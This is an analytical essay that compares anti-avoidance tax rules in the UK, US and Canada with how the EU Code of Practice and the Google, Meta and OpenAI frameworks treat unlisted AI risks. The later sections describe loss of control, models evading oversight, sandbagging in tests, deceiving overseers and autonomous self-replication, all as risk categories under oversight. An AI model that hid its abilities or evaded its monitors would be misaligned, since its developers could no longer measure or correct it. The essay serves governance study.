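In December 2010, the British government asked Graham Aaronson, a senior tax barrister, to study whether the country needed a general anti-avoidance rule. According to guidance from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC, 2020), his group recommended a narrow rule aimed at abusive schemes, and the government broadly agreed. Britain therefore calls its version a general anti-abuse rule.

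The *Finance Act 2013* applies two tests to a taxpayer's arrangements. The first is whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of their main purposes, which is true of plenty of ordinary tax planning. The second is whether the arrangements are abusive, meaning that entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this second test the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if someone else could reasonably disagree.

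The Act lists three matters to consider along with all the other circumstances: whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer means to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A deduction much larger than the real loss, such as a £1 million claim by an investor who lost £50,000, may indicate abuse unless Parliament anticipated it. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time helps the taxpayer's case.

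HMRC must prove that the arrangements are abusive and that its correction of the tax bill is "just and reasonable". So if the evidence is evenly balanced, the tax result under the specific rules stands.

### The advisory panel

HMRC must normally refer a case to the GAAR Advisory Panel before cancelling a tax advantage under the rule. Three panel members give an opinion on whether the arrangements were a reasonable course of action. Their opinion does not bind a court, but the court must take it into account, along with any HMRC guidance the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted.

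In May 2018, Treasury minister Mel Stride told Parliament that twelve GAAR Advisory Panel opinions had been published, all in HMRC's favour (*General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel*, 2018). Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 by June 2022, at least 80 percent of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors. The file of the panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) has the case number 31, and at least one more opinion followed in July, so the panel has probably received a little over 30 cases in 13 years. Some opinions may be unpublished, because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can anonymise it (*Tax avoidance*, 2017).

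These 19 opinions affect many people because HMRC can apply an opinion about one arrangement to equivalent ones. Tax Adviser reports that HMRC had issued over 3,700 notices on this basis by 2021, which is nearly 200 for each opinion.

The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 2 March 2020* (2020) concerns an inheritance tax scheme rather than pay. Inheritance tax is normally 40 percent of the value of an estate above a tax-free allowance. Section 28 of the Inheritance Tax Act 1984 exempts some gifts of company shares to a trust for the company's employees, which helps owners who want to pass a business to their staff. In this case, the taxpayer bought shares in a new company and gave them to an "employee succession trust". If someone with a taxable estate of £3 million moved £1 million in this way, the eventual tax would fall by £400,000. The family would gain overall only if it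 could still benefit from the money, perhaps because relatives worked for the new company.

The panel concluded that neither entering into this arrangement nor carrying it out was a reasonable course of action. That is unsurprising given the statutory factors, because setting up a company in order to give it away looks contrived, and the result is very different from an owner handing over a working business.

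The panel reached the same conclusion about similar schemes in its *Opinion Notice issued on 29 October 2024* (2024), about five months after HMRC's referral, and again in January 2026, about seven and a half months after referral. The first opinion may still have deterred some taxpayers, since those who used the later schemes may have acted before it came out.

The panel sided with the taxpayer in April 2022, apparently for the only time in a published opinion. Owners of small companies can borrow from the company instead of taking taxable pay or dividends, so the law taxes such loans if they are still outstanding nine months after the company's year-end. In this case, the borrower repaid the loan through transactions between companies in the same group. Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers* reports that the panel thought the arrangements contradicted the law's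 policy and exploited a shortcoming, but were still a reasonable course of action. The panel could reach this view because the Act requires decision-makers to consider those factors but makes none of them decisive. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022) now offers the case as guidance on arrangements that may not be abusive. Some creative compliance therefore remains lawful in Britain even when the panel recognises it.

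Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that panel members from tax practice and big business would tolerate more avoidance than the general public. The panel's run of opinions against taxpayers may be weak evidence against this, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer. If it refers only extreme schemes, a lenient panel and a strict one will give the same answers. HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel's members, so taxpayers could also doubt its independence.

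### The penalty

At first, a taxpayer who lost under the British rule generally paid only the tax that the scheme had avoided. For arrangements entered into since 15 September 2016, the taxpayer also pays a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage.

Without a penalty, a taxpayer who tries a scheme to save £100,000 gains that amount if HMRC misses it and loses nothing if HMRC catches it, ignoring fees and interest, so the scheme is always worth trying. With the penalty, the taxpayer loses £60,000 if caught, so the scheme is worth trying only if the chance of being caught is below 62.5 percent. That is still a high figure, but the penalty at least gives cautious people a reason to stay away. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent penalty for a developer that deliberately trains a model just below the compute threshold.

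In his April 2019 answer, Stride said HMRC had not yet charged any of these penalties because it first had to receive and investigate the tax returns (*General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel*, 2019). Parliament has also made people who design or sell defeated schemes liable to penalties. The panel advises on those cases too, including one about disguised pay in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026).

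### The United States and Canada

Over 75 years, American courts built on *Gregory* to develop the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Some courts had previously accepted either condition alone. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit must show that the profit is substantial compared with the tax benefit. A deal expected to earn $1 million before tax and save $50 million in tax would probably fail.

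The US has no outside panel, and the taxpayer usually has the burden of proof. The penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Relying on good professional advice is no defence. Congress limited the test to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant" but left the courts to define that word, and they have disagreed. In 2023, a federal trial court in Colorado treated relevance as part of the test itself when it ruled against the telecoms company Liberty Global. In *Patel* (2025), the US Tax Court held that judges must decide relevance separately, before applying the test.

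Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. In Deans Knight, decided in 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule to a deal that had stayed within a precise test. The company had about C$90 million in losses and other deductions that it could not use. Canadian law restricts the use of old losses after someone acquires control of a company, which generally means enough votes to elect most of the board. An investor stayed below that threshold but obtained much of the same power by contract. The majority held that this abused the restriction. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control and that the court was disregarding its choice.

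The government was already consulting on changes to the rule. KPMG's *Consultation on GAAR Proposals* (2023) responded to proposals for a preamble, a broader definition of an avoidance transaction, a provision on economic substance and a penalty. Parliament enacted versions of all four. A transaction can now be caught if seeking a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, whereas previously it escaped if its main purpose was something else. A significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. Under the preamble, the rule can apply even if the government foresaw the strategy, so taxpayers cannot defend a scheme by arguing that Parliament knowingly left the gap open.

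| | UK | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central test | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangements as reasonable | No real economic change, or no substantial non-tax purpose | Misuse of a provision or abuse of the tax law as a whole |
| Burden of proof | Tax authority | Usually the taxpayer | Taxpayer on purpose, government on abuse |
| Independent opinion before use | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty | 60% of the tax advantage | 20% or 40% of the underpaid tax | 25% of the tax benefit, avoidable by disclosure |

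### Can taxpayers know their duties in advance?

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and a GAAR makes this harder. *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Suarez's (2023) submission for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, asked for a rule that gives "reasonably predictable" results so that taxpayers can comply with it. Taxpayers can face this difficulty before officials get involved. According to HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2021), British taxpayers have to apply the rule to their own tax returns without waiting for a notice or a panel opinion.

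Britain's safeguards answer much of this objection. If there is a reasonable case on both sides, the taxpayer should win, and a court must consider the approved guidance that was in place when the taxpayer acted. HMRC's guidance also gives many examples of ordinary planning that the rule does not affect. But people can learn little from the published opinions about cases between ordinary planning and clear abuse. Tax Adviser complained that the opinions mostly repeat one another and asked for a broader range. To make the boundary clearer, HMRC would have to refer some doubtful cases, and it would probably lose more often.

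The legal scholars Rebecca Prebble and John Prebble (2010) accept that GAARs conflict with the rule of law's demand for certainty but think they can still be justified. This seems right for a narrow rule like Britain's. The people who face the most uncertainty have usually chosen an unusual transaction for its tax result, and they can avoid the uncertainty by choosing an ordinary one. The American version is harder to defend on these grounds because it combines an unsettled test with a penalty that applies even to taxpayers who honestly relied on advice.

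### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

The evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce tax avoidance is thin. *The Effect of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule on Corporate Tax Avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) compared listed companies before and after China's rule took effect in 2008 and found less avoidance afterwards. But the same law cut the standard corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 percent, which also made avoidance less profitable. The rule applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of Chinese companies outside it to compare with.

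Researchers would have the same difficulty in Britain. The year after the GAAR took effect, Parliament let HMRC demand disputed tax up front from users of many avoidance schemes, which removed the advantage of delaying payment. A fall in avoidance after 2013 could come from either measure. Researchers also cannot observe avoidance directly, so they often infer it from the gap between a company's reported profits and its tax. That gap also reflects reliefs that the legislature wanted companies to use.

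Official figures don't show whether these rules deter avoidance. Stride (2018) said in *Tax Avoidance* that the government expected the British rule to raise £235 million but that its main purpose was deterrence. He said "initial evidence" suggested it was working, but cited none. Congress's tax staff predicted that codifying the American doctrine would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years. Both figures are forecasts rather than measured revenue. The small number of British cases is also inconclusive, because HMRC would refer few schemes if the rule had deterred most of them or if HMRC were reluctant to use it.

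## The EU Code of Practice, Google and Meta: risks outside the named list

A tax authority or a court decides when to apply a general anti-avoidance rule. Under AI safety frameworks, the developer usually makes the comparable decision first, by judging whether a risk missing from its published list is serious enough to add. The EU has tried to constrain that decision through a code of practice, while Google and Meta have each written their own language on unlisted risks.

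Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models that the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires every provider of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies, while other providers must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Google signed, but Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

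### Four named risks and a search for others

Under the chapter, developers identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. CSET notes that developers must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable. A risk the developer never identifies does not go through this process.

Every signatory has to assess four risks for each model the chapter covers:

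- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for example because a model makes it easier for a novice to produce a weapon
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

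This list is close to a bright-line rule. A developer must assess every danger on it, even one it thinks is far-fetched, but may conclude that its model adds little to that danger.

The chapter's Measure 2.1 adds an extending clause for other systemic risks, which the developer applies in three steps:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk and what could cause it.
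3. It decides, from that analysis, which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

Under the Code, developers making the list should use general evidence, such as research literature, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. They should also use what they know about the model and similar models, including from monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel and other bodies that the office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

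To select a further risk, the developer applies the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The case is stronger if, for example, the harm would develop quickly, could set off other harms, would be hard to reverse or could be caused by a few people, but none of these features is essential. The developer also considers the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as deceiving users) and the circumstances of its use, including its tools and number of users.

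Suppose a new model is so good at finance that thousands of firms let it trade for them. Copies of the model might react to bad news the same way and sell at once. That would be a risk to economic security, one of the Code's examples of a risk to society. The problem could spread through every product built on the model and cause damage within minutes. The developer could reasonably select this risk, but it could also argue that ordinary trading software already poses the same danger, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The Code has no scoring system that would settle the question.

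If the developer selects the trading risk, it must write scenarios for it, analyse it, define an acceptable level and apply any safeguards needed, as it must for the four named risks. It therefore has a commercial reason to find that the risk is not systemic. To address this, the Code requires the developer to explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office receives

The developer's safety framework describes its process in general terms, and the developer must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five working days of confirming the framework. A separate report on each model describes how the developer searched for other risks, which systemic risks it identified and why it considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. In some circumstances, the developer can submit an interim report and complete it within 15 working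 days.

The Code does not expressly require developers to explain every decision to drop a risk they had considered. Those explanations would help the AI Office most, because the most likely failure is that a developer leaves out a risk it should have included. The public will see even less, because developers must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The developer thus applies the clause first, and the regulator can check the result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) somewhat eases the regulator's burden of proof. Signatories accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A developer that makes only a cursory search would therefore often have to show that this was enough to rule out such risk. But if the AI Office thinks a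 developer has missed a risk, it still has to make the case, and the developer knows the model much better.

The office does have one advantage over any single developer because it can compare reports. If four companies with similar models identify the trading risk and a fifth does not, the office can ask the fifth why. Comparing reports would not help if all five overlooked the risk, or if each knew that the others preferred not to mention it.

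The outcome also depends heavily on who in the company decides whether a new risk counts. An employee whose launch would be delayed by identifying a risk should not be the only person making that decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, interprets Commitment 8 and covers four responsibilities that developers must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report focuses mainly on this allocation, on the grounds that it is the least clear part of the commitment.

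### METR's template for a framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into its own policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote this template in the voice of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain. The template has no official status, and METR does not present it as an ideal framework. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

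The template exists in at least three versions. The oldest of these, found in a copy from July 2025, follows the third draft of the Code rather than the final text, and METR later linked to it as the previous version, dated April. It identifies the same four categories of systemic risk as the final Code. A separate part on exploratory research includes open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers, to "discover unforeseen risks", so even this version provided for risks outside the four categories.

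The version of 13 August 2025 follows the final Code and moves the search for other risks to the start of the process. The imaginary developer reviews a wide range of risks, including the concentration of power and threats to economic security. It always selects the four named risks and may add others, depending on their characteristics and the model's abilities, tendencies and uses. Its published model cards (documents that describe a model and its testing) list the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. This is more than the Code expressly requires, and it would make omissions much easier to notice.

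The 18 November version also draws on a new Californian law. Its selection criteria now include a risk's ability to spread through the value chain, which brings them closer to the Act's definition, but it drops the August version's examples of unlisted risks. Under its timetable, the developer repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions for models that have not changed or that it will soon replace.

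These changes follow new rules, so they are not evidence that any developer has discovered a new danger. A company could also adopt the August or November wording and never select a fifth risk, because the template lists matters to consider but does not specify what combination of them would be enough.

### Google's promise to keep looking

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, relies mainly on "critical capability levels", which are capability thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google defines them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyber attacks and for harmful manipulation. A fourth domain covers both AI systems that speed up AI research and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The four domains roughly match the Code's four named risks.

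For risks outside its named list, Google says it will "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" and update its approach "as appropriate". It draws on its own lists of risks, internal expertise and outside research. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year, but does not commit to a specific method of searching for new domains. Its test is whether a risk could be significant or severe, and the framework does not name the people who decide.

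This open wording is weaker than it looks, because Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches none of the framework's defined levels. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning is persuasive for the scenarios Google used to define the levels, but not for one it hasn't considered. The trading model might reach none of the levels, and its risk would then count as acceptable under the framework.

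Google could still restrict that model under its other policies. For unlisted risks, the Code also commits Google, as a signatory, to more than its own framework does. If Google's search under Measure 2.1 identified the trading risk, it would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable, even without a matching level in its framework.

Version 3.1 introduces "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the weapons level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a weapons attack. Stealth and situational awareness refer to a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches that level if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out"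 that it would significantly undermine human control.

The stealth level is worded so that Google starts periodic risk assessments without waiting for proof that a model would escape control. These assessments also cover risky uses inside the company. Google applies lighter requirements at tracked levels than at critical ones. Only models at a critical level need a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

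Both tracked levels extend Google's coverage to weaker models and smaller harms in domains it already monitors, but neither covers a new kind of danger. Google says it may add tracked levels for additional risks as its analysis develops. That would be an easier way to respond to a new risk than defining a full critical level, but Google has not committed to using it.

### Meta's four criteria

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version was public by May 2026, "currently focuses on" catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is not among them. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent rather than from a model's abilities. It describes scenarios that could produce each outcome, then tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any of them.

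Meta's wording on unlisted risks is firmer than Google's. It says it "will also include" other risks that it identifies through threat modelling, the practice of working out step by step how a harm could come about. It holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs new tests if it finds any. It also uses research literature, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. But a risk must satisfy all four of Meta's criteria:

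- It is plausible, with an identifiable path to the outcome and at least one scenario that Meta can simulate.
- It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It is "net new", so nobody could currently bring about the outcome as described without general-purpose AI.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people feel its catastrophic effects immediately or have no feasible way to repair them.

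These resemble four features proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google and Meta. The Forum recommends using its features to analyse newly identified risks and decide whether to include them formally. Meta has made its version a strict test. It is stricter than the Code's, which treats the speed and permanence of a harm only as supporting considerations.

The trading risk would probably fail Meta's criteria. Automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in US share prices in 2010, so Meta could say that the outcome is not net new. The harm in that crash was immediate, but prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. If persuasive chatbots slowly changed what millions of people believed, by contrast, the damage would not be instantaneous, and Meta could argue that education or better moderation would repair it. Meta acknowledges that some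 serious harms will fail its criteria and leaves them to other safety processes.

Meta's clear criteria make its decisions easier to predict and criticise than Google's, which are made "as appropriate". The criteria may also lead Meta to add fewer risks, even though its promise is firmer than Google's. Meta says it may also remove outcomes that no longer meet the criteria. If criminals became able to use ordinary software for something that once needed advanced AI, that outcome would no longer be net new and could be removed, even though it would be just as harmful.

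One part of Meta's framework does cover risks that Meta does not understand. A model reaches the highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta says this includes novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot adequately estimate. Treating such uncertainty as a reason to stop is unusual in these documents. The provision's scope is unclear, however, because a novel risk may not fit any threat scenario that Meta has written down.

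Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level. With each release, the company publishes a report that explains its decisions for every risk area, so outsiders can examine how it treated the listed risks. They will have more difficulty seeing which unlisted risks Meta considered and rejected.

| | EU Code | Google, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
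| Named risks | Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear); loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Weapons (same four types); cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber; loss of control |
| Duty to look further | Follow a set process for each model | Keep assessing other domains and update "as appropriate" | Include any risk found through threat modelling that meets the criteria |
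| Test for adding a risk | Specific to advanced capabilities, significant EU impact, able to spread at scale | Could be significant or severe | Plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable |
| Who applies it first | Developer | Google | Meta |
| Outside check | AI Office | AI Office, through the Code | AI Office, through the Act |

If Meta puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the Act requires it to assess that model's systemic risks, even though it refused to sign the Code. This duty extends beyond the three areas in Meta's framework and covers any systemic risks from manipulation. The AI Office would then have to judge a method Meta chose itself, without the Code's agreed steps for comparison.

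### Twelve frameworks compared

Google and Meta say little about how they would find a new kind of risk, which is fairly typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

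They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion received one of seven scores, from 0 percent if the framework did not mention it to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Each group counted for a quarter of the total. Google DeepMind, for example, scored 22, 21, 27 and 11 percent in the four groups, for an average of about 20 percent.

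Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Meta scored 21 percent. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The immaturity of the field therefore only partly explains the low scores, since other companies had already made many of the missing commitments.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 0 percent for committing to a process to identify unknown risks, and the other four scored 10 percent. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that testing might reveal new risks but did not describe a process for finding them. A general promise to keep looking, like Google's, receives a low score on this scale.

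Meta did better on two related criteria about the period after release, scoring 50 percent for its process for identifying new risk areas and 75 percent for feeding discoveries back into its risk analysis. The low scores for unknown risks are therefore less representative of Meta than of most of the other companies, although the researchers noted that Meta did not say how often it would hold its threat-modelling exercises.

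Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written. A company might search carefully for new risks without publishing its method, or publish a good method and not follow it. Scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Some figures in the revised paper are inconsistent. For example, it gives G42's governance score as both 38 and 42 percent. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the near-absence of commitments on unknown risks is too consistent for these problems to explain.

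The frameworks are also changing quickly, and companies have replaced at least three of the twelve. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026, Google moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April, and Meta replaced the framework in the study with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

### Discretion and comparisons with competitors

The researchers gave lower scores to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" than to firm commitments. They found that companies sometimes moved from firm to loose wording without explaining why. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google said it would update a model's safety case in response to new tests and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it said only that it might update safety cases if it thought this necessary. Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 keeps that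 phrase and still doesn't require Google to update safety cases.

Unlisted risks require some discretion, because nobody can write a test in advance for a danger they haven't imagined. But a developer can be precise about how it searches for them. It could commit to searching every six months, involving outside experts, and publishing its reasons for rejecting each candidate risk. Anyone could then check whether it had kept these commitments, even if they disagreed with its conclusions. The Code partly does this by specifying the steps and sources while leaving the conclusion open.

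Stelling and colleagues also criticised clauses that measure risk against what competitors do. Google's framework has such a clause. When deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected. If they are, releasing its own model probably adds little danger. This is a releasing clause because it can let Google accept a model that would otherwise need stronger safeguards.

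Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each blocks 99 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse. One company weakens its safeguards and blocks only 90. A second company can then argue that dropping to 90 as well would add little risk, since attackers can already use the first company's model. If another company later drops to 80, the rest can use the same argument. The attackers' success rate has then risen from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100, although each company after the first could justify its decision.

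The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". It also points out that a fixed standard may handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. In the example, if the fifth company kept blocking 99 attempts, it would lose customers and attackers would go elsewhere. No single framework can solve this, because the outcome depends on what all five companies do.

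Google judges whether a model has reached its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's carelessness does not change the thresholds. It considers competitors later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders who see that a threshold has stayed the same may not notice if the protection required above it has fallen.

Version 2 of Meta's framework appears less open to this objection than the version in the study. The researchers had criticised the earlier version's highest threshold because a model reached it only by uniquely enabling a threat scenario, so a competitor's similar model could keep Meta's below the threshold. In version 2, a model also reaches the highest level if its continued development could contribute substantially to a scenario. Several of Meta's cyber scenarios use what would be feasible without advanced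 AI as a baseline, which is fixed like Google's.

Some comparisons with other models are easier to defend. The Code exempts a model from security duties if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, and nobody can withdraw the weights that are already available. Google's clause instead depends on safeguards that competitors could still improve.

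### Additions to the lists so far

Developers add risks to their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all revised the risks they cover in their second-generation frameworks. It is harder to find a risk that a developer discovered through its own open-ended search and then formally added to its framework.

Google's clearest addition is harmful manipulation. Its first framework, from May 2024, did not include this domain, but Google said there that it might add further risks. It added manipulation in version 3.0, in September 2025, about two months after the Code made it one of the four mandatory risks. Stelling and colleagues found that Google was then the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four domains they looked for. The timing suggests that the Code's list influenced the change more than Google's own search for risks did, although Google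 had also been researching manipulation.

Meta's addition of loss of control comes closer to a real use of an extending clause. Its first framework, in February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but allowed for adding new areas. Version 2 added loss of control, a change Meta attributes to internal research and threat modelling. Meta had not signed the Code, so the Code did not commit it to this change. But the risk was not new, since the Code and several competitors' frameworks already included it.

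In both cases, a developer added a risk that was already on a widely known list. A regulator or campaigner who wants developers to take a particular risk seriously may therefore achieve more by getting it onto the Code's mandatory list than by relying on each company to identify it. Signatories' reports to the AI Office could contain evidence against this, because the office may be the only outsider that knows if a developer has identified a fifth systemic risk under Measure 2.1.

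## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Like Google and Meta, OpenAI publishes a list of the dangers it monitors and decides for itself when to add to the list. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its framework required. In September, it released its first model at the framework's highest level of danger, then shelved that model's successor over problems for which the framework sets no level.

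### The text in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document the company first published in December 2023. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had concluded that the text, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

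The April 2025 version of the framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new one by late November, and it judged its Astra model in September by the 2025 definitions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes newer practices that seem to supplement the framework, such as safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage of use.

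OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the four dangers that the EU Code names, including harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, lists only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September.

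### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
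| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

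Before deploying a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For one with Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

These thresholds are less precise than the EU's compute figure. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, but the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". But the thresholds are harder to evade by changing how a model is trained. A small model that imitates a larger one can stay under the EU's compute threshold, while OpenAI's framework covers it if its abilities increase unexpectedly.

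The first version of the framework relied more on scores. OpenAI rated each model's risk again with its safeguards in place, and Fortune (2025) reports that it had promised not to release a model above "medium" risk. An earlier OpenAI statement (2025) says it could continue developing a model only if the score was "high" or below. In the second version, OpenAI dropped this approach, which it now calls flawed, and replaced the score with the standard that safeguards must be sufficient. This may be better engineering, because a safeguard can fail in ways that a test of the model's abilities would not reveal.

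OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet its criteria for tracking. They have no High or Critical levels. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use
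- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources on its own
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For each of these, OpenAI lists a "potential response". If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI would find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities.

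The framework commits OpenAI to putting a risk on the tracked list if it meets five criteria. Four of them closely resemble Meta's, which OpenAI acknowledges as an influence: the harm must be plausible, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI adds that it must be measurable, meaning the company can "construct or adopt capability evaluations" that closely track the potential for harm. Elsewhere, however, the framework says only that OpenAI "may decide to monitor" a real risk on one list or the other.

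The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework, including additions to the tracked list, go through the same process, so nobody outside OpenAI has a formal say in them. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment the framework covers, although the post also deals with earlier stages.

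### Risks that OpenAI cannot measure

Requiring tracked risks to be measurable can keep a serious risk off the tracked list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list in 2025, partly because building them requires scarce materials and secret expertise, which suggests that an AI model would add less danger. But OpenAI's other reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which is grounds to doubt any estimate of the risk, including a low one.

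The better a model is at sandbagging, or hiding its abilities, the less OpenAI can learn from testing it, so the most dangerous sandbagging is also the hardest to measure. OpenAI can still respond to sandbagging in a tracked category, but no threshold requires it to hold back a model for sandbagging alone.

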